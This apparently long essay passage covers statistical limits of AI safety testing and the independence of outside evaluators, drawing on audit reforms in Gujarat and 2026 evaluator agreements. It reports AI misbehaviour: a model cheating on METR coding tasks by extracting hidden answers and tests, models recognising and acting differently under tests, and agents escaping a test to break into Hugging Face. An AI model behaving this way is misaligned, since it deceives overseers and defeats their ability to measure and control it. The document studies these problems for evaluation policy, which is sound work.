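These are rates per attempt, whereas a regulator will usually set a limit per year. Suppose 1,000 capable attackers a year each try once to extract virus instructions from a model and, pessimistically, every success leads to a catastrophe. To keep the yearly risk below 1 in 3,500, fewer than 1 in 3.5 million attempts can succeed. Demonstrating that would take more than 10 million trials without a single success.

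The number of attempts also depends on what happens after a failed one. An attacker who loses an account each time gets fewer tries than one who can start again without penalty. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) finds that a clean record puts an upper limit on the risk of a long campaign only when combined with a model of what an attacker loses with each failure.

Developers can also repeat a test until they pass. A developer whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a test of the right size. If it takes ten independent tests and submits the best result, its chance rises to 40%. The buyer therefore needs to see every test, including those the developer abandoned.

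A count of known failures also leaves out the kinds that nobody has seen yet. The standard estimate of the chance that the next trial will reveal a new kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of trials. If 12 kinds have each appeared exactly once in 10,000 trials, the estimate is 12 in 10,000. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on this chance that remains valid however often the developer checks it and whenever the developer stops testing. On records of real coding sessions, this method gave tighter bounds than the standard estimate with a simple correction for repeated checking. The basic version assumes that the test tasks are drawn at random from the tasks users will bring, and an extension handles known differences between the two.

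### Why 300,000 prompts are not 300,000 trials

The 3/n rule assumes independent trials. Trials on a single model would be independent if each prompt were a separate random draw from real use, but testers rarely choose prompts that way. They often write a modest number of templates and vary the wording. A model that resists one version of a template will probably resist the next, so each extra version adds little information.

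Statisticians approximate the effective number of trials as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. A clean record on 300,000 prompts is then worth about 88,000 independent trials and supports a claim of roughly 1 in 29,000. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation and recommends models that represent the correlation directly.

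The number of trials falls much further when the attackers are experts. If an expert sends 100 prompts, adapting each to the last answer, they make up only one trial by Kaur's count. A second trial would require someone to start again with no knowledge of the first attempt.

Failures in use are also correlated, because all copies of a released model have the same weaknesses. If one attacker publishes a prompt that causes a failure, thousands of others can use it the same day. The failure rate that testers measured before release would then be far below the actual rate.

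Even many independent trials cover only the conditions of the test. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The queries came mostly from ordinary users, so the comparison does not show whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could show this, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

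Developers can narrow the gap with their own records. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes an attempt to forecast how often OpenAI's GPT-5 models would misbehave after release. The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. If a harm appeared in none of 1.3 million independent conversations, the upper bound on its rate would be about 1 in 430,000. But the sample includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and a careful attacker would probably opt out.

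### Errors that more trials cannot fix

A test may find nothing because the testers did not try hard enough. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model and narrowed its assessment. A voluntary standard for evaluators states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

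A buyer can check the testers' effort with a positive control, which is a model already known to have the dangerous ability. If the testers can't draw the ability out of that model, their failure with a new one means little. Let q₁ be the probability that the procedure succeeds against a dangerous model and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. When the procedure fails, the odds that the new model is dangerous change by a factor of

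(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

In an illustration by Kaur, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unacceptable models (q₁) and 10% of acceptable ones (q₀). One failed campaign then divides the odds that a model is unacceptable by nine, which lowers a buyer's suspicion from 50% to 10%. With a fixed set of prompts, it would take about 4,400 clean answers to get equally strong evidence that a failure rate was 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, its failure would lower a 50% suspicion only to 40%. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build suitable control models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed against them.

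Models may also recognise that they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that frontier models did much better than chance when asked to sort transcripts into tests and real use. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. The rate of recognition may be higher, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

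The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. Anthropic adjusted the internal workings of Claude Sonnet 4.5 so that it would mention being tested less often. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) recounts that the model then became more likely, in some cases, to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. But when other researchers inserted or removed such remarks in the written reasoning of open-weight models, which anyone can download, the models' answers changed little or not at all. The two findings are compatible because the experiments used different models, and because a remark in the written reasoning may have little effect even if the recognition behind it has a large one.

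A model's ability to recognise a test can bias the result in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which introduces a test of this ability, notes that a model may behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because it detects that it is in a simulation where its actions have no consequences. Running more tests does not remove the bias, because if a model adopts the same good behaviour whenever it detects a test, a thousand clean results may add little to the first few. NPR quotes Dan Selsam of OpenAI, who warns that evaluators are losing the ability to test how models behave when they believe nobody is watching, and Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who sees fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals.

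If a test becomes so easy that a model answers every question correctly, the score doesn't measure how far the model's ability exceeds the hardest question. A perfect score on a test of safeguards may only mean that the developer has blocked the attacks in that test. According to Kaur, new kinds of attack still succeed against models that resist nearly every attack in a public benchmark.

Customers may not use the version the evaluators tested. A developer can change the model, its instructions, its tools or the filters around it, and small changes can affect the result. METR believes the exact wording of the task instructions can influence how often a model cheats. A test report should therefore identify the whole configuration, and the contract should list the changes that require a new test.

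### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how these problems could affect a contract. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR uses the results to estimate a 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time.

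METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. It also exposed a task's hidden tests by putting code into interim submissions.

METR normally counts an attempt in which the model cheats as a failure, which may understate what the model could have done without cheating. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding these attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

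Suppose a government pays a developer to hold reserve safeguards, and pays more for a more capable model because it needs more of them. One version of this invented contract pays $1 million a year per hour of time horizon. Another pays $20 million for each full doubling since GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model for which METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes. (The example ignores any changes to METR's tasks in between.)

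| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Payment by the hour | Payment by doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | $11.3 million | $40 million |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | $71 million | $80 million |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range | Over $270 million | At least $120 million |

The scoring rule changes the hourly payment by a factor of about 24. Paying by doublings reduces the factor to about three, which is still a difference of $80 million. Under either contract, the developer would gain if cheating counted as success. If the government charged developers for capability, developers would prefer to count cheating as failure. The parties should therefore agree on the rule before the test.

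An agreed rule would not have been enough here. Under METR's usual rule, the interval of 5 to 40 hours corresponds to between $0 and $60 million in the contract based on doublings. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It concluded from the long-term trend and from other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

The contract needs a provision for a test that produces no valid measurement, such as a provisional payment followed by a different test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. An evaluator paid only if it reports a number would find it harder to decline.

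### When a safety score measures capability

A buyer can also pay for the wrong thing even when the score is accurate. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied whether safety benchmarks measure anything different from general capability. They combined the results of 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, into one capability score for each model. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in those results among 26 chat models. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer. A correlation of 100% would mean that the two rankings were identical.

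| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
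| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking hazardous biological knowledge | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety progress.

A property that correlates highly with capability can still be important. For example, a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better for its users. But developers already have commercial reasons to make models more capable, so a government that paid for higher TruthfulQA scores would largely be paying for improvements that would have happened anyway. The negative correlations indicate where a safety margin shrinks as models improve. More capable models knew more that could help someone build a biological weapon, so their developers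 needed stronger safeguards to keep the margin constant.

The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of what to measure. Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. One common measure, the Brier score, was 95.5% correlated with accuracy across language models because it also rewards correct answers. A measure of calibration error alone was 20.1% correlated with accuracy.

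The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not describe current ones. A low correlation with capability does not prove that a benchmark is good, since random scores would have one too. A buyer can still use the study's recommendation and ask the developer to report how closely each safety score follows capability.

### Putting the evidence together

A buyer can ask the developer to combine its evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer gives evidence for each step and lists the assumptions on which the argument depends. In the earlier virus example, the safeguards had withstood 300 hours of expert attack, which gave a margin of 200 hours. A safety case for that margin might include these assumptions:

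| Assumption | Evidence for it | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers will spend no more than 100 hours | Records of past attacks | A longer attack on any similar model |
| The testers are as good as the attackers | They defeated a deliberately weakened version | Outsiders succeed where the testers failed |
| Recognising the test did not change the result | Similar behaviour in tests built from real conversations | Worse behaviour in use than in tests |
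| Customers use the version that was tested | Records of the full configuration | A change to the model, tools or filters |

The developer's argument depends on the four assumptions in the table as well as on the 300 hours. If each assumption has a 90% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is only about 66%. The developer should therefore have a second argument that does not depend on them, such as one based on identity checks that would stop an attacker who had defeated the filters.

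The measures also need different weaknesses. Five public benchmarks with similar prompts can all miss the same attack. A better combination would be an expert attack with a positive control, a sample of real conversations and a test set the developer has never seen. Kaur recommends that independent bodies hold such test sets under controlled access, so developers cannot train on the questions. Evaluators can then repeat the test with fresh questions after each important change, and at times the developer does not choose.

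Kaur also recommends that developers publish in advance the harms they will test for, the sampling method and the decision rule, which makes it harder to redefine success afterwards. For each result, the report should state the number of independent trials, the number of failures, the upper bound and the success rate against a positive control. Most of this costs little, because the developer already has the data.

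Outside reviewers can then examine the reasoning one part at a time. For Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, METR published separate reviews of the sections on automated research and on misalignment in high-stakes settings. A reviewer who finds one assumption weak can ask for more evidence for it without repeating the whole evaluation.

Reviewers still have to use judgment when they weigh 300 hours of expert attack alongside a million clean conversations. Kaur suggests calculating the most that each type of evidence could prove, but doubts whether the method would work on real safety cases, which mix numbers with qualitative argument. The contract should at least specify what happens when an assumption fails. If someone spends 250 hours attacking a similar model, the claimed margin falls from 200 hours to 50, and the developer should have to report the drop without waiting for the next scheduled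 test.

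## Keeping evaluators independent: payment, access and publication

A safety case is only as reliable as the reviewers who look for its weak points. In most AI evaluations, the developer chooses the reviewer and decides what the reviewer can see, and sometimes it also pays for the review. This can bias the findings in the developer's favour even if nobody asks the reviewer to lie.

Selection alone can cause the drift, even if no evaluator alters a result. Suppose a model's safeguards would hold for 100 hours of expert attack, and five honest evaluators would produce estimates scattered around that figure with a standard deviation of 30 hours. A developer that always hired the evaluator with the highest estimate would publish an average of about 135 hours. The developer can't see the estimates in advance, but it can read each evaluator's past reports and guess who is lenient.

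An evaluator that hopes for another contract also has a reason to soften its findings. In money terms, softening pays when

r × V > d × L

Here V is the value of future work with the developer, r is how much an honest but unfavourable report raises the chance of losing that work, d is the chance that someone discovers the evaluator softened the report, and L is what the evaluator would then lose. If future work is worth $5 million and an unfavourable report raises the chance of losing it by 40 percentage points, honesty costs the evaluator $2 million on average. If the chance of discovery is 5% and discovery would cost $20 million in lost reputation, softening the report costs only $1 million on average.

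Few evaluators would make this calculation deliberately. More often they make small judgment calls, such as whether to put a borderline result in the summary or an appendix, and each one is slightly easier to settle in the client's favour.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required many of its more polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the environmental regulator. The regulator certified the auditors and limited how many plants each could audit, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

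*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the regulator on 473 plants. A lottery assigned 233 of them to a reformed system, while the other 240 continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Each of the reform's four parts changes a term in the rule above.

| Change | How it worked | Effect on the auditor |
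|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A lottery matched auditors to plants | The plant could not reward leniency with more work (lower r) |
| Central payment at a fixed fee | A common pool paid every auditor the same amount, enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit | The plant could not withhold the fee, and the auditor could afford to do the work |
| Back-checks | Independent technical staff repeated about a fifth of the readings, chosen at random | False readings were easier to catch (higher d) |
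| Pay for accuracy, second year only | Auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks | Errors cost money (higher L) |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the dust and soot that leave a chimney. Back-checks found that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, which suggests that many auditors chose a passing number instead of measuring emissions.

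The reform made auditors about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. Auditors who worked in both groups reported more truthfully under the reformed system than at the plants that hired them directly, so the improvement came from the conditions of the job rather than from hiring more honest auditors.

The plants' emissions also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. If readings followed a bell curve, a fall of that size would take a plant from the middle of the distribution to about the 42nd percentile. The change was modest, but the researchers had altered only the auditing, not the pollution limits or the penalties for exceeding them.

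More checking might not have had the same effect. In a related experiment, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four researchers arranged for the regulator's own inspectors to visit some plants much more often, but compliance rose only slightly. The researchers suggest that inspectors found fewer extreme violators on the extra visits, which were assigned by lottery, than on the visits they chose themselves.

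Random assignment, central payment, the fixed fee and back-checks all began together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. On the invented figures above, honest reporting would have become more profitable than dishonest reporting if either the client had lost its influence over future work, which reduces r to zero, or the chance of discovery had risen from 5% to anything above 10%. The fee might have mattered by itself, because plants that hired their own auditors often paid less than a proper set of measurements would cost. Pay for accuracy began a year later, so comparing the two years gives a hint of its effect, but by then the auditors also had a year's experience of the back-checks.

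A buyer who copies only one part of the reform therefore cannot count on the 80% improvement. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment for its whole audit scheme in 2015.

### Credit ratings and Arthur Andersen

Credit-rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Moody's started charging the companies that issue the bonds in 1970, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974, when it also switched to charging issuers. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after that switch. While only Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's did. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too, its ratings rose to match.

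The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006. Payment by issuers was only part of the cause of these errors, since the agencies also used models that underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide.

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron until Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other services. When Carl Bass, an Andersen partner, objected to some of Enron's accounting, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account. Andersen collapsed in 2002 after its staff destroyed Enron documents.

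Many economists had expected reputation to keep auditors honest, because Arthur Andersen's good name was worth far more than any single client. But the partners who ran the Enron account depended on Enron much more than the firm as a whole did, and most of the loss from a damaged reputation would fall on colleagues in other cities. The same could happen at an AI evaluator if one team's work depended on one developer.

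The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002, went less far than the Gujarat reform because companies still pay their auditors. But a committee of independent directors must hire the auditor, the auditor cannot sell most kinds of consulting to the same client, and a public board created by the act inspects the auditors' work.

### Free evaluations still depend on the developer

METR, a non-profit evaluator, has a stricter funding rule than any of these. According to METR, it is funded mainly by donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. A small part of its income comes from a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office. It does accept free tokens, the units in which developers sell the use of their models, and it discloses any conflicts of interest that it cannot remove. METR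 reported that it was already receiving computing credits from developers when its tests were still informal pilots.

Other evaluators take fees. CNBC (2026) reports that Anthropic pays Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, directly to test Anthropic's safeguards and whether its models behave as intended. Anthropic said it was paying because the work was urgent, and that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources.

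Even if a rule bans fees, evaluators still depend on developers for access to unreleased models and internal records. A developer that disliked an evaluator's last report can refuse its next request. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, made this point in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, saying that evaluators have privileged access but know "that it comes at a cost".

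An investigation in the summer of 2026 gives some evidence of that cost. In July, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine its records of the attack. According to CNBC, METR took no payment. The researchers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the work took six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

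OpenAI then redacted non-public information from the report, and the researchers changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. According to The Indian Express, they said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they also said their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting had been influenced by the risk that a harsh report might deter developers from inviting evaluators in after the next serious incident.

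That is a reasonable worry, and METR and Redwood deserve credit for admitting to it. The Gujarat auditors had the same incentive, but with money at stake instead of access. Nothing suggests that METR and Redwood's report was false, but a reader can't tell how much blunter it would have been if the developer could not refuse the next investigation.

### The agreements of 2026

Until the autumn of 2026, most outside evaluators tested a model remotely or reviewed documents the developer sent them. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access to its internal systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September to bring in such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly promised something similar.

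Leading AI companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement, at the end of September. It encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted by CNBC. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it does not specify how evaluators should work, what they should have access to or who should pay them. The companies and evaluators had to negotiate those terms themselves.

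Anthropic announced its terms for outside evaluators on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers. In the first, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may challenge in public. The third tier adds access similar to an employee's, with publication rights similar to the second tier's.

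METR is in the third tier. Six of its staff have desks at Anthropic, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance and encourages employees to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on similar risks.

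SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider wider access and publication rights afterwards. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators while the two sides get used to working together.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's view that the work also supports its commitments under the White House Accord. The four have different jobs:

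- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company's intentions and whether its safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and has provisionally agreed to test its monitoring system again.
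- Transluce will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI uses to check a model's behaviour late in training.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers to monitor and debug training.

Apollo's terms, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are the most detailed. A team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, which will list the questions the team could not assess. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that the access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and that OpenAI can withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property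 or technical difficulty.

OpenAI had already tried a smaller arrangement from 21 July to 11 August, when one researcher each from METR and Redwood attacked its monitoring system. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two researchers could consult internal code, documents and some technical staff, but OpenAI accompanied them on site, and the devices it lent them never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in later evaluations.

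In every one of these arrangements, the developer chose the evaluator. The other terms varied a good deal.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator can see | Who controls publication | Can the evaluator disclose redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what internal risk teams see, except customer data, legal material and model architecture | METR, apart from redactions in fixed categories | Yes, and it can dispute them |
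| Anthropic's second tier | More than the first tier, less than METR | The evaluator, apart from redactions | Yes, and it can dispute them |
| Anthropic's first tier (SecureBio) | Material for one narrow question | Anthropic, which must approve the report | Depends on Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Agreed models, data and periods, and staff OpenAI has approved | Apollo, apart from redactions, which can cover evidence | Yes, and it can explain their effect |
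| METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Summary only, with redactions by OpenAI | No |

### The evaluators' own conditions

On 18 September, before any of the autumn agreements, researchers and evaluators published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It now has more than 200 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI. Some of the others work for METR, Transluce or SecureBio, which would carry out the evaluations, so the letter is partly a statement of what the suppliers want. It asks for five things:

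1. Evaluators should be independent. Developers should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to their findings.
2. Each developer should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and speak directly to the company's board. Redactions should protect only specific critical interests, within a time limit.
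4. Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and the evaluators' funding should survive such findings.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff.

The first condition is looser than METR's rule, because it allows a developer to pay a fee that does not depend on the result. Anthropic could therefore pay Faculty without breaching it. The clause about other business is harder to satisfy. Accenture, which owns Faculty, announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to sell services based on Anthropic's models to large companies. Faculty's staff may be frank, but the consulting fees Enron paid its auditor show why a buyer should ask how much an evaluator's parent company earns from the developer being evaluated.

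Goodfire's work with OpenAI raises a similar question. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable without being acquired. He leaves readers to judge Goodfire's motives, but he thinks its role looks much like contract work for OpenAI. That description seems fair, since the main readers of its findings will be OpenAI's researchers. The work may well make models safer, but a buyer should not count it as independent scrutiny.

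Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closest to the fifth condition, although it withholds model architecture. OpenAI's agreements are further from it, even though Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

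Mowshowitz accepts that the four organisations are well chosen and that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but he concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. Narrow access can still be enough to answer a specific question usefully. METR, for example, can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying. But readers may mistake four separate investigations for a general inspection of the company.

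None of the arrangements gives an evaluator much protection under the fourth condition. METR can criticise Anthropic without losing income, because it takes none from the company. But an evaluator can still lose access if the developer can decline to renew their agreement. An honest developer would give up little by promising to continue access for a fixed period, whatever the first report concludes.

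### Trade secrets

Developers reasonably fear that an embedded evaluator may learn how a company trains its models and how much computing power it uses, and then work with a rival. Some of this information could also help criminals or hostile governments. A Reuters article in The Indian Express reports that the companies discussed having employees observe embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Reuters also saw an existing contract that can prevent evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, a restriction that is normal in the technology industry.

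Critics reply that the information a company wants to keep secret sometimes also explains the danger. Suppose a training method rewards a model for finishing tasks quickly, which teaches it to hide its mistakes. The method is valuable to a competitor, but evaluators must describe it to explain why the model hides its mistakes and whether later models will too. Someone familiar with the companies' past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to disputes and redactions.

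Two people familiar with the talks said that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. One of them said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed by 8 October. Anthropic said that the description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said that it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

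Separate teams seem better than exclusivity for preventing leaks between companies. An evaluator that can serve only one developer at a time loses all its embedded work if that developer ends the agreement. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC, so the six people it has at Anthropic are more than a tenth of the organisation. Anthropic and METR chose separate teams. The six share nothing about their work with METR colleagues, even those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a policy with six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted even within METR.

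According to Clubic, Anthropic withholds model architecture despite the separation, because evaluators may also work for other companies, but it says it will generally try to share even the architecture, after an internal review, when the stakes justify it.

Redactions are less harmful when the evaluator can say that they exist and how much they matter. METR had tried this before the embedded agreements. For METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model might sabotage work. METR then assessed the redactions in the public version, including their scope and whether it agreed with Anthropic's reasons for them. Readers still could not see the redacted passages, but an outside evaluator had read them and was free to object.

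For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several developers shared their best internal models and other private information. METR wrote a private report for each developer, and the developers approved which non-public facts could appear in the combined public version. This arrangement works well for getting competitors to take part, but it gives the public less assurance because each developer decides which of its own private information is safe to publish.

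### Who can talk to evaluators

Employees can tell an evaluator things that aren't in the company's documents because nobody wrote them down. Von Arx said they "help you find your blind spots". A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed that this source can be fragile.

At the start of the month, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he said OpenAI had told him orally that it fired him over how he communicated with METR. He said the company gave him no details and that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

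Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, as KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. In their published letter, the three fired researchers said he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang warned that the remaining staff would conclude they could be fired next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups.

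OpenAI rejects this account. In a statement printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it says a thorough investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It refers to "a significant breach of trust" that goes beyond what their letter describes. OpenAI also says it has never fired anyone for raising concerns, agrees with the letter that models need to stay monitorable, and remains committed to outside assessors. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that the company told the Wall Street Journal the misconduct went further than sharing information with an outside organisation.

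OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private and has not published the evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Most of the outside commentators Mowshowitz read believed the researchers, but they had no more evidence than other outsiders. The case affects evaluators whichever account is right, because OpenAI employees now know that three colleagues lost their jobs, that at least two of them blame their contact with evaluators, and that nobody has publicly explained what contact was allowed.

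The November agreement with Apollo restricts which OpenAI employees Apollo can speak to and what it can publish from those conversations. OpenAI selects the employees, although Apollo can suggest others. If an employee who is not on the list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so the employee can't discuss a serious concern with Apollo in confidence. Apollo can publish information from conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it in another way, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

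The confirmation rule has a sensible purpose, since an engineer may be wrong about another team's system and publishing the mistake would be unfair to the company. The list of approved employees is harder to defend, because the developer can leave out the people most likely to disagree. METR instead asks for private interviews with staff in its proposal of 14 October, which NDTV summarises.

The Gujarat reform suggests choosing interviewees by lottery as a compromise. Suppose 400 employees work on a model and ten of them know about a problem. An evaluator that interviewed 30 people at random would have a 55% chance of meeting at least one of the ten, and 60 interviews would raise the chance to 81%. If the developer chose the interviewees, the chance could be zero. A lottery also makes it harder to identify an employee who reports the problem, because that employee did not ask for the meeting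 and dozens of colleagues were interviewed too.

The AI Evaluator Forum's fourth condition protects evaluators from retaliation but does not mention the employees who help them. An agreement should therefore state in writing what employees can share, and that employees who follow those rules are doing their job.

### Applying the Gujarat reform to AI

The four parts of the reform do not transfer equally well to AI. A lottery needs a pool of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had many people who could measure chimney smoke, but few organisations can judge whether a frontier model would sabotage its developer. If only three are qualified for a job and one has a conflict of interest, a lottery between the other two does little more than stop the developer from picking its favourite.

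Even if the developer pays, someone other than its management can choose the evaluator. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley model, a committee of independent directors would choose. If a government pays, it can choose the evaluator itself, and a lenient report would no longer help the evaluator win its next contract. Licensing evaluators would widen the pool, but Gujarat's auditors were also certified, and they failed to report most violations.

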